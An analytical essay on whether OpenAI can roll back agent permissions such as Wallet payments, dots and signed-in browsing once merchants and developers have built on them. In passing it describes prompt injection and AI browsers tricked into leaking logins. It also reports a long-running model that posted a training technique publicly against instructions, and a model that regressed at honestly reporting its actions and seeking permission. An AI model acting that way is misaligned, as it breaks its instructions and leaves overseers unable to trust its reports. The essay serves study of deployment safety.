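# Withdrawing permissions from AI agents after merchants and developers have integrated

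## Agent permissions and the OpenAI products that carried them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as clicking through a website, sending a message or buying something, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. An agent's permissions are the actions it is both allowed and technically able to take, such as signing in to a website, reading a mailbox or paying with a card. Since January 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has released a series of agents with increasingly broad permissions, and shops, software developers and payment companies have built systems that depend on them.

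Businesses that have built on such a permission have a practical interest in whether the company can take it back. The question also matters for AI safety, because AI companies tend to release new abilities in stages and defend this partly by saying they can reverse a stage that turns out badly. Reversing a stage would mean withdrawal, which here covers any act that takes a permission away, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI's agents are a good test because the company has launched seven such products in under two years and has already closed four.

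OpenAI's software is only one of the places where a permission sits, though, and most of the difficulty in taking one back starts there.

### One purchase and the four places it can stop

Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber in Ohio wants running shoes for under $100 and asks an agent to buy a pair from a shop's own website. The agent is a dot, OpenAI's name for an agent that keeps working between conversations, and it pays with ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI launched in November 2026. The order needs four permissions: OpenAI must offer the feature, the user must authorize the agent, the website must accept it, and the payment credential must be valid for the purchase.

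The provider, here OpenAI, runs the agent and has to offer the feature to the customer. When Wallet opened, it served only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro who were 18 or over and had an eligible US card, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. If the shopper in Ohio was on the cheaper Plus plan, the purchase could not go through. By 2 December it could, because US Plus subscribers now had Wallet too, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published the same day, extended dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, but Wallet stayed in the US. A subscriber in Berlin can therefore have the same agent on the same plan but cannot use Wallet for its purchases.

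The permissions a user grants last for different lengths of time. The user adds a card to Wallet once. If the shop requires an account, the dot can, with the user's permission, fill in a login saved in 1Password or in ChatGPT's own password manager. For every order, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. That approval covers only one order, but a login can last longer than the task that needed it. OpenAI warns in its *ChatGPT release notes* that a session its agent opens on a website may stay signed in for future tasks. A user who decides against the shoes at the fingerprint prompt stops the order, but the agent may still be signed in to the shop account.

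Even when the feature, the user's approval and the card are all in order, a purchase can fail because the shop's website blocks the agent. Many sites run software to keep out automated visitors, and in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) OpenAI asked businesses to make sure they do not block agents by accident. OpenAI also publishes instructions for sites that want to admit the cloud browser its agents use. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a profile in a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, OpenAI's 2025 agent put a cryptographic signature on every web request it sent, following a public standard called HTTP Message Signatures, together with a header naming chatgpt.com. A shop can use the signature to recognise the agent and then admit or block it. The browser label on the same requests is less reliable, because it could look like ordinary Chrome's and a site that relied on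 it could easily mistake the agent for a person. Constantin reported that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

The last permission is a payment token, which the card network (American Express, Mastercard or Visa) issues once the user approves. The token stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real details. Without a token, the agent cannot pay through Wallet. A token can also be a very narrow permission. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes tokens for Instant Checkout, an earlier feature for buying things inside the chat, that work only for a specific amount at a specific merchant. A valid token does not guarantee a sale, because fraud-screening systems sometimes mistake a legitimate agent purchase for one made with a stolen card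 and decline or cancel it. Merchants and payment companies both screen for fraud, so such a refusal is hard to attribute to one side and may involve both.

OpenAI, the shopper, the shop and the card network can each block the shoe purchase, but none of them can complete it alone. This makes Wallet purchases easier for OpenAI to withdraw than to restore. OpenAI can end them on its own by switching off the feature, though that does not by itself sign the user out of the shop, remove the shop's rule allowing agents, or dismantle the card networks' systems for issuing tokens. If OpenAI switched Wallet off for a month and the shop began blocking agents in the meantime, the agent still couldn't buy the shoes after OpenAI restored the feature.

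Most agent tasks depend on permission in fewer than four places. Reading a public web page requires only the provider's feature and a site whose operator does not object. Summarising an inbox also requires the user to grant access and the mail service to keep the connection open. The agent needs the payment credential only when it pays for something.

### How permissions grow, and who builds on them

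A permission expansion is a change that lets an agent do something new, act with less human approval, or serve more people. OpenAI's release notes for the second half of 2026 list many of them. On 25 August the company let its ChatGPT Work agent handle tasks inside the user's own account on some websites that require a login, which is known as signed-in browsing. OpenAI suggested uses such as booking an appointment at the motor vehicle office and looking up the cost of bloodwork in an insurance portal. The user types the password into a login screen that the model cannot see, and the agent then continues the task.

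An expansion in what an agent may do without asking can be much less visible. On 14 September, OpenAI made new health-record connections in ChatGPT follow the user's general setting for connected apps. That setting is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it, so ChatGPT can draw on the records without asking each time. It still asks before a sensitive step such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen to skip the repeated questions. The change added no new ability or product, so anyone who followed OpenAI only through its launches would have missed it. It is probably also among the easier expansions to undo, since no outside business had to build anything for it.

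OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the agent's additional tools and broader reach gave it a higher overall risk profile than its predecessor, even with stronger safeguards. The risk it discussed most was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them when it reads the page during a task. An agent that can only read might pass on false information, but one that is signed in to the user's accounts might send private data to the attacker or take a harmful action on the site. Such harm could make a provider want to withdraw a permission.

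By then other businesses may be relying on it. An integrator is a merchant, developer or platform that has built something dependent on an agent's permission. Merchants typically build a product feed and a checkout endpoint. The product feed is a structured list of the shop's goods, prices and stock, which the merchant uploads and keeps current so that the assistant can show the goods. The checkout endpoint is an address on the merchant's servers that receives orders from the agent. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe, ChatGPT sends the order details to that address, and the merchant accepts or declines the order. If it accepts, it charges the customer through its usual payment provider and ships the goods.

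How much work integration takes depends on the merchant's existing payment processor. OpenAI advertised that a shop already using Stripe could switch on agent payments with as little as one line of code, while a shop with another processor had to adopt either a Stripe interface for shared payment tokens or the protocol's own specification for delegated payments. OpenAI was recruiting merchants when it made the one-line claim, which covers only the payment step. The shop still has to supply its product data and respond to orders.

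Developers build apps and plugins that connect their services to ChatGPT so that an agent can read data or take actions in them. The Zendesk plugin, for example, lets an agent read a company's customer-support tickets and draft replies. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI called them connectors in 2025 and later apps. In July 2026 it replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory, where a single plugin can bundle apps with instructions for using them. It told users that the change did not affect their existing app connections. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that an agent could reach more than 4,000 apps this way by late September.

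Adding a firewall rule to admit OpenAI's browser is a lighter kind of integration. A shop is not an integrator if agents can use its ordinary website without any changes. If OpenAI withdrew the permission, that shop would lose some orders but would have no code to throw away.

### The products

OpenAI brought these permissions to the public through seven launches.

| Product | Launched | What it newly allowed | Still available in December 2026? |
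|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | An agent that scrolls, clicks and types on websites, run from a site of its own | No |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | The same actions from inside ChatGPT, plus a terminal and connections to apps such as Gmail | No |
| Instant Checkout and ACP | 29 September 2025 | Buying a single item from a merchant without leaving the chat; a standard by which merchants connect | Instant Checkout no, ACP yes |
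| Atlas | October 2025 | An agent inside the user's own browser, alongside the user's tabs and logins | No |
| ChatGPT Work | 9 July 2026 | Tasks lasting hours across apps and files; signed-in websites from 25 August | Yes |
| dots | 29 September 2026 | Agents that keep working between conversations | Yes |
| ChatGPT Wallet | 13 November 2026 | Paying on merchants' own websites with a token, once the user approves | Yes, in the US |

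A "no" in the last column means that the named product has closed, but does not indicate what happened to the permission. OpenAI moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT agent, as it announced in the release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), on the day the newer product launched. ChatGPT agent has since closed too, and its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, directs people to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI scheduled Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, to stop working on 9 August 2026. Instant Checkout ended in March 2026, according to Newswav's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*.

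Of the remaining products, ChatGPT Work is the general-purpose one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that splits a long project into steps and produces finished documents, spreadsheets or websites. Users can start it on a task or schedule it to run. Dots need less prompting. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and runs on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. It might then watch the household's internet bill for months and look for a better deal when the price goes up. It might also notice that a television the user bought three weeks ago is on sale and draft a refund request, which it files once the user agrees. People can reach their dot through ChatGPT, Slack, Teams and, for some US subscribers, text message.

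To be useful, a dot needs standing access to a person's apps and accounts while that person is doing something else, so OpenAI would have more to undo if it wanted to narrow what dots can do. The number of people who have a dot has also grown quickly. At launch, OpenAI offered dots to eligible Pro and Business Premium subscribers, but not to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and left dots off by default for large organisations on its Enterprise plan. Nine weeks later, dots were available worldwide on the Plus plan, which cut the price of having one from $100 a month to $20, and were on by default for Enterprise.

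OpenAI has been more cautious about letting agents spend money. It trained ChatGPT agent to ask before making a purchase, had Instant Checkout users confirm each step, and now requires a security check for every Wallet order. Constantin reported that the company expects users, over time, to hand purchases to their agent entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. The shopper in the Ohio example would then set a budget once and no longer see the fingerprint prompt, which is now the user's last chance to stop an order.

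## The claim that each stage of deployment can be rolled back

If OpenAI lets agents spend freely within a budget and the results are bad, it could bring back the fingerprint check on every order. That would be a rollback, a return to the permissions of an earlier stage because of a problem in the later one. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing AI systems in stages and using what it learns from each to decide on the next. Rollback matters to the case for this approach because a company that can always go back a stage has less need to be right before it moves forward.

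OpenAI has written a lot about learning from each stage of deployment but much less about reversing one. It does not promise in any of its main statements on the subject that every stage can be rolled back.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI made its plainest statement about adjustable access in June 2020, when it announced its first commercial product, an API that let other companies' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI wrote that it could not easily predict what people would build with the model. Offering an API and widening access over time felt safer than publishing the model, because nobody can adjust access to an open-source model that turns out to have harmful uses. The company also said it would cut off customers who used the API for purposes such as harassment or spam.

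OpenAI's promise there concerns individual customers who misbehave. In the rest, it claims only that it can keep adjusting a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI did not promise to withdraw a kind of access if it proves harmful, though the two statements together are easy to read that way.

By 2023 the emphasis had moved to learning. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its plan for developing AI systems generally smarter than humans, OpenAI argued for deploying weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of releasing systems came to outweigh the benefits, but it did not specify a trigger. It also called for public standards on when a company should pull a model from production use. No such standards existed yet, and OpenAI did not propose any.

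*How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, says OpenAI deploys iteratively to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits of AI into people's hands. None of these reasons depends on rollback. If a model's risks were unacceptable even relative to its benefits, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only tools that the AI had developed. These measures all restrict what is released in the first place. The paper also mentions humans being able to "deactivate capabilities as needed", in a passage about what OpenAI thinks AI systems that run on personal devices or form networks of agents should allow.

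The nearest thing to a rollback commitment dates from July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that companies must combine testing before deployment with monitoring, safeguards that intervene, and "the ability to pause or roll back when needed". In a pause, unlike a rollback, the provider intends to restore the permission it switches off. OpenAI had just paused access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, because during limited use inside the company it took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and let a limited group use the model again. However, the users affected by the pause were the company's own, and no merchant or developer had built a business on the model.

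OpenAI's firmer commitments apply before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delaying the Astra model while the company strengthened safeguards, and at first restricting the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It expresses "a willingness to slow down" when protections are not sufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later the same month, asks for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be a check on training and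 would not cover permissions already released.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes how a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move forward, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). After public release, OpenAI relies on the model's tendency to behave as intended, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and later investigations that look for misuse across many accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Neither outlet reports a review that would move a released feature back a stage.

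OpenAI has committed to checks before release and to action against abusive customers, and it has stated a general belief that it should be able to pause or roll back deployment. Readers have to infer any promise to reverse each stage. The distinction matters because lawmakers have begun to treat companies' safety frameworks as a way to hold them to account, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. The study scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria because it was unclear what the frameworks committed each company to do.

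### The argument in four premises

OpenAI has not set out the case for reversibility as a formal argument, but anyone who relies on it needs something like these four premises:

1. The provider can switch a permission off, and this ends the exposure.
2. The provider will do so despite the cost to integrators and to itself.
3. The provider notices problems in time, and keeps the permission off until it has fixed them.
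4. Nobody else can keep the permission alive or forbid the provider to withdraw it.

Rolling back a stage of deployment may be possible technically but not legally or commercially. For example, a travel company might build its booking system around an agent's permission to pay, under a contract guaranteeing a year of service. The provider could switch the permission off immediately, since the feature runs on its own servers, but doing so may breach the contract. Commercially, the provider might survive losing this one partner but not the reaction of two hundred others who start to wonder whether to stay. OpenAI's 2020 announcement was about the technical ability to withdraw access to a model, and it predates the card tokens and shop logins that agents now use.

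A switch that failed, or that took days to reach every user, would be evidence against the first premise. OpenAI has built a good switch for research, called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permission checks. According to 日本時事新聞, the system acts where the model's output is produced, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, output from frontier research models also stops.

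The premise also requires that withdrawing an agent's permissions end the exposure, and this part is harder to meet. The residue of a withdrawal is whatever it leaves in place, such as an open session at a shop, copied data or an order already on its way. In 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model posted a training technique to a public contest on the code-sharing site GitHub, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak did little obvious harm, but if the model had posted a customer's medical records, closing the submission would have done little to help the customer.

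The second premise, that the provider is willing to roll back a permission, would be in doubt if a provider knew of a serious problem and left the permission on because merchants depended on it, or announced a withdrawal and dropped it after complaints. Integrators have reason to complain about a withdrawal, since they may have to rewrite software and retrain staff. The provider also loses income and some of its reputation as a reliable partner when it withdraws a permission.

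In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Pearl (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with a task. Those faults bear directly on agent permissions, so the cancellation is some evidence that OpenAI is willing to make sacrifices over them. But customers had never received the model, so they could not have integrated it. Acting on the same faults would be harder with a model that thousands of shops already serve.

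It would count against the third premise if harm went on for months before the provider noticed, or if the provider restored a permission without fixing the fault. When OpenAI brought back its long-running model, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This roughly satisfies the premise, although OpenAI assessed its own repair and restored only limited, internal access.

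Even with excellent monitoring, a provider may act late if it demands too much proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought *How we think about safety and alignment* subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He was criticising the standard for release, but the same standard would also delay withdrawal. Evidence about a new kind of agent is seldom incontrovertible in its first months, when withdrawing a permission would be least disruptive.

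Stopping a single task is a much smaller step than withdrawing a permission, because the agent keeps the permission for its next task. For Astra-class models, OpenAI runs a monitor that can detect possible unauthorised behaviour and halt the agent. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, whereas a task sent through the API simply stops. The monitor may also give OpenAI early warning of a wider fault.

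A court order that kept a feature running would be the most direct evidence against the fourth premise, and a binding contract might do the same. A permission can also persist after the provider withdraws it if users give the same logins to a rival's agent, or if other companies keep using an open standard that the provider helped write. A shop that blocks agents doesn't count against the premise, because it ends a permission rather than prolonging one, though it may well cause trouble for a provider that had planned only a pause.

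A single permission that a provider cannot withdraw would refute the claim that *each* stage can be rolled back. A weaker claim, that a provider can undo most expansions without excessive expense or disruption if it acts early, could be true despite several such permissions. The weaker claim is also more useful to test, because someone has to say which permissions are the exceptions.

### Collingridge's dilemma

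David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the main general objection in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so integrated into the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust from untarred roads. Congestion and exhaust fumes became obvious problems only after cities had grown around the car.

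Collingridge called a technology entrenched when other technologies and habits have adjusted to it, so that removing it means changing them as well. An agent's permission to buy things can become entrenched too. A shop might add a product feed, then drop an older ordering system because few customers use it, then plan its staffing around the orders that agents bring. If a flaw in agent payments turns up in the second year, the shop no longer has much of what it would need to go back to selling without agents.

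The problem for the four-premise argument is that the longer a provider waits for solid evidence of a problem, the more integrators build on the permission and the more disruptive withdrawing it becomes. If the provider acts on thin evidence instead, it will sometimes withdraw a harmless permission, and its partners will be warier afterward. Each premise could look plausible on its own, yet the provider might never have enough evidence to act while the disruption would still be acceptable.

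Collingridge thought forecasting would rarely be good enough to escape the dilemma, but he did not consider controlling technology hopeless. He asked instead how decision-makers could keep their choices correctable. A decision is correctable if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and with few resources, and the mistake does limited damage in the meantime. He also wanted decision-makers to look for signs of error rather than wait for others to report them.

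He is hard for defenders of staged release to oppose because he recommends something close to what they say they are doing. They disagree about whether the stages can still be corrected once other businesses have integrated. That depends a good deal on design. A payment token that works for one order leaves little to correct afterwards, while a standing budget would let an agent make many purchases before anyone noticed a mistake. A shop that keeps its ordinary checkout working can keep selling if it loses its agent traffic.

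The dilemma is also only a tendency. A permission becomes entrenched through what other people build on it, which varies widely even between permissions that are equally old or popular. The change to ChatGPT's health-record prompts, for example, left almost nothing to become entrenched, because no integrator had built on it. Collingridge's worry applies most strongly to checkout, app connections and anything else that requires merchants or developers to invest.

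### Early plans for taking access back

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams tackled the practical side in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), one of the first detailed treatments of what an AI developer should do when a model proves dangerous after release. They borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity. Their options range from mild to drastic:

- block particular users, or admit only approved ones
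- limit how often people can use the model
- remove a capability or feature, such as access to outside tools
- forbid certain uses
- shut the model down

Most of these narrow a permission rather than remove it, by limiting its scope or who has it. This is better than having only an off switch, because a provider unwilling to cut off every merchant might still be willing to cap purchases at $50 for a week. O'Brien and colleagues also expected the developer to prepare the response in advance, monitor for trouble, carry out the correction and then manage the recovery.

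"Deployment Corrections" describes several obstacles to restricting or withdrawing a model after release. A developer may not recognise a dangerous capability when it appears. Corrections cost money and can hurt customers who rely on the model, and a company that restricts its product alone may lose business to competitors that do not. The paper therefore recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain dedicated teams, and agree with downstream users beforehand that such corrections are allowed. The last recommendation matters most to integrators. A merchant who agreed at the outset that the provider might suspend payments without notice has less ground for complaint and more reason to keep an alternative ready.

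The framework does not cover models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can no longer control access to them. Agent permissions are an in-between case that did not need lengthy treatment in 2023. The model stays on the provider's servers, as the framework assumes, but the login is with a shop and a card network issues the payment token.

Later work has added more guidance on when to stop a deployment than on how to reverse it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those mitigations were missing. Several companies have since written similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluations after deployment and conditions for halting development among their shared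 features. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to show how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, allows risk assessment to continue after release and to draw on monitoring and incident investigations. That should help a provider notice a problem, but it does little to settle who bears the cost when the provider acts on it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, urge developers to grant agents only the permissions a task requires. They also rank loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. A bad purchase that the shop refunds would score low on both. An agent that spreads stolen credentials to other systems would cause more persistent harm, because revoking the agent's access would no longer stop the damage.

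Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems towards broader permissions and higher-stakes uses, and they call for emergency response plans that are easy to enact. Their advice to grant fewer permissions in the first place is probably the most reliable, since a provider never has to withdraw a permission it did not give. It also conflicts most with the interests of a business whose product improves each time the agent is allowed to do more.

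### If rollback fails

Staged release could still be worthwhile without rollback. Suppose, for example, that a new permission would be worth $1 million a month to users over two years, or $24 million in all, but has a one-in-ten chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make it cost them $15 million a month instead. The flaw becomes apparent after two months, gains and losses rise in proportion to the number of users, and a rollback, where possible, is instant and complete.

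| How the provider releases the permission | Average result over two years |
|---|---|
| To everyone at once, with rollback if the flaw appears | Gain of $18.6 million |
| To everyone at once, with no rollback | Loss of $14.4 million |
| To 5% of users for two months, then to everyone if no flaw appears, with no rollback | Gain of $18.1 million |

In the last row, the first 5% of users keep a flawed permission for the full two years, at a cost of $18 million if the flaw exists. The other 95% never receive it. Staging therefore achieves almost as much as rollback does, because the provider can decline to expand the release. This is usually far easier than withdrawing a permission, since nobody has integrated yet and the provider needs no one's consent to keep a feature at its current stage.

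Checks before launch matter more when neither protection is available. On the same numbers, a provider releasing to everyone with no rollback would need the chance of a flaw to be below about 6% for the launch to be worthwhile on average. If it could roll back after two months, the chance could be as high as about 44%. A company that overestimates its ability to roll back will therefore accept weaker evidence of safety than it should.

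OpenAI's reasons for iterative deployment mostly hold even if it never withdraws a release. The company can use what goes wrong in one release to improve the next, and people have time to adjust. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* presents a similar case, that preparing for much stronger AI is easier when change is gradual and there are concrete systems to think about. Customers affected by a fault can also get a repair that leaves the permission in place and spares integrators the disruption of a withdrawal.

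Rolling back at a small stage depends on that stage revealing the flaw, and some flaws appear only at scale. Criminals have little reason to plant hidden instructions on shopping sites while only a few thousand agents visit them. A few weeks of use without trouble would then be weak evidence about what will happen when millions of people have agents that can pay. The provider also has to wait long enough before expanding again for slower problems to appear. OpenAI extended dots from its $100 plan to its $20 plan in nine weeks, which leaves little time for that.

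## Closing a product versus withdrawing a permission: Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI has closed four of its seven agent products, but a company can close a product without withdrawing any permission. A permission can also shrink while a new product takes over everything else the old one did. When OpenAI shut Operator, its first web-browsing agent, subscribers lost access to its web address but got an agent that could do more. When it shut ChatGPT agent a year later, subscribers could no longer send an agent into their online accounts from a phone, and those on the Plus and Pro plans waited almost seven weeks to get that ability back.

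### Five kinds of withdrawal

A provider that takes something away from its agents is usually doing one or more of the following:

- retiring a named product, whose permissions may end with it or move elsewhere
- replacing a product, by moving some or all of its permissions into a successor
- pausing a permission, with the stated intention of restoring it
- narrowing a permission, by limiting what it covers, who has it or what the agent may do unapproved
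- rolling back to an earlier stage because of a problem in the later one

One act can fall under several of these categories. Suppose OpenAI discovered that thieves could trick agents into buying gift cards, so it closed ChatGPT Wallet and went back to having users type in their own card details. It would have retired a product, narrowed what agents can do, and rolled back a stage. If it had closed Wallet because too few people used it, agents would have lost the same ability, but that would not count as a rollback.

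One can classify a case by listing what the agent could do, for whom and with what approval, on the day before the change and again on the day after. If nothing on the list has shrunk, the provider has merged or renamed a product and withdrawn nothing. If something has shrunk, the provider has narrowed the permission, or ended it if nothing is left. Identifying a pause or a rollback also requires the provider's explanation or good evidence from somebody else, because those depend on what the provider intended and why it acted.

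The lists need to show which users and devices have each permission. A permission can disappear from phones on the same day that it reaches free users' laptops, and a single entry for "signed-in browsing" would hide both changes. Companies also tend to phase changes in, so the day before a change may fall on different dates for different subscribers. The lists record only what the provider permits, and an agent may still fail at a permitted task, for example when a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors.

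### Operator: the site closed and the permission grew

Operator is the easiest case. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent that worked in its own remote browser. OpenAI released it to Pro subscribers in the US on 23 January 2025. The user took over the browser to log in, enter payment details or solve a CAPTCHA. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and to decline banking transactions. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work.

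ChatGPT agent kept the remote browser and the takeover procedure when it launched on 17 July. It added a terminal, app connections, a faster text-only browser and the option to repeat a finished task on a schedule. OpenAI offered it immediately to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro, and to Enterprise and Edu customers from 8 August. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and Plus subscribers got 40. The approval rules hardly changed. The agent asked before buying anything, required supervision when it sent emails and refused bank transfers.

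So ChatGPT agent could do more than Operator, for more people, with about the same approval. Operator's website stayed open for a few more weeks, until August 2025, which gave subscribers time to switch. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait for ChatGPT agent, but by June 2026 OpenAI was offering it in every country it served.

OpenAI had said at the start, in January, that it would extend Operator to more plans and build it into ChatGPT once it was confident that the agent was safe and usable at scale. By July it had noticed that many requests people gave Operator were better suited to deep research, its tool for writing long reports, and it wanted one agent that could do both jobs. Closing Operator was the last step of an expansion that OpenAI acknowledged would raise the overall risk.

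Closing Operator also disrupted other businesses very little. OpenAI had worked with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Uber and several others on Operator, but the agent used the same buttons and forms as a human customer and needed no custom connection. A grocery shop that had allowed Operator could expect ChatGPT agent to use the same pages. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI would withdraw a permission that its partners wanted to keep.

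### Atlas: a browser closed and its agent moved

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser for Macs. Anyone could download it, but only Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could use its agent, which worked with the user's own tabs and logins. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other apps and files on the computer. On sensitive sites such as banks, it would pause to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out, so that it could not act in their name.

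On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, which gave users 31 days' notice. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed them to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and a browser inside the new ChatGPT desktop app for Mac and Windows.

The two replacements handle logins differently. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the desktop app's browser keeps its own cookies and logins, so the user has to sign in to each website there. The extension works in the user's Chrome profile and can use sites where the user is already signed in. That makes it the closer match to Atlas, and people can use it without changing browsers. On 31 August OpenAI extended it to Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

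The agent gained abilities that OpenAI had denied it in Atlas. The built-in browser can download files, and on the desktop, a feature called Computer Use lets ChatGPT click, type and move files across the user's other apps. OpenAI also widened access by making ChatGPT Work available in the desktop app on every plan, including the free one.

Approval is harder to compare. In the desktop browser, ChatGPT asks before it uses a new website, unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a more permissive setting. OpenAI's guide to that browser does not mention Atlas's supervised pause on banking sites. Someone who relied on that pause may now have less protection, even with the extra prompts.

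When Atlas closed, users' bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history did not move automatically, and company administrators had to find out who was using Atlas and rewrite internal instructions. But these were the inconveniences of changing browsers, and the agent had more permissions afterwards than before. Website owners who had followed OpenAI's advice to add ARIA tags, which label a page's buttons and menus for software such as screen readers, could keep them because the tags are useful for much more than Atlas.

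OpenAI presented the closure as a consolidation. In a farewell message reproduced in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, the company thanked users for their "leap of faith" and said that what it had learned from them had gone into the new products. There were also commercial reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) connected the decision to a plan, reported in March, for a single desktop "superapp", and to a wider effort to drop side projects and catch up with its rival Anthropic. Atlas had also fallen behind its main competitor, Perplexity's Comet browser. According to figures from the security firm HUMAN Security, cited by PPC Land (2026), Comet accounted for about 47% of web traffic from AI agents in May 2026 and Atlas for 20.3%.

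The Next Web also reported that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details, though it did not present this as a motive for closing Atlas. Closing Atlas would have been a strange response to the attack, because OpenAI let the agent keep working in signed-in accounts on the desktop, gave it access to more of the computer and offered it to free users. The attack may still have influenced how OpenAI built the new browser.

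### ChatGPT agent: a closure without an announcement

In June 2026 OpenAI still offered ChatGPT agent to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers. According to OpenAI, the agent paused when a website needed a login. The user took control of the remote browser and typed the password while ChatGPT stopped taking screenshots, and then the agent resumed. The agent ran on OpenAI's computers, so a subscriber could start a task from a phone.

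On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which took over this kind of task. The announcement covered the closure of Atlas but did not mention ChatGPT agent. The release notes did not mention it either, then or in the following months, and ChatGPT agent's own release notes stop at August 2025. By about mid-August, OpenAI had added a notice to the agent's help page saying it was no longer available and people should use Work. The rest of the page still explained how to start the agent and which plans included it.

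OpenAI usually gives more notice than this. It gave 30 days' notice before it retired the DALL·E GPT, an image generator inside ChatGPT, and 29 days before it removed an old model, GPT-4.5. It also announced the retirement of custom GPTs, the chatbots users had built for themselves, well before switching them off. But it gave no public date for retiring an agent that many people paid to use and that could act inside their accounts.

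Subscribers had to use OpenAI's community forum to work out what was happening. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, the user Bradleycooper reported that agent mode had vanished from the tools menu. Pasting in a saved tag brought it back until the page reloaded, so the user suspected that OpenAI was switching it off from its servers. A forum representative signing as Mark G. replied that the team was investigating and suggested typing "@agent" instead.

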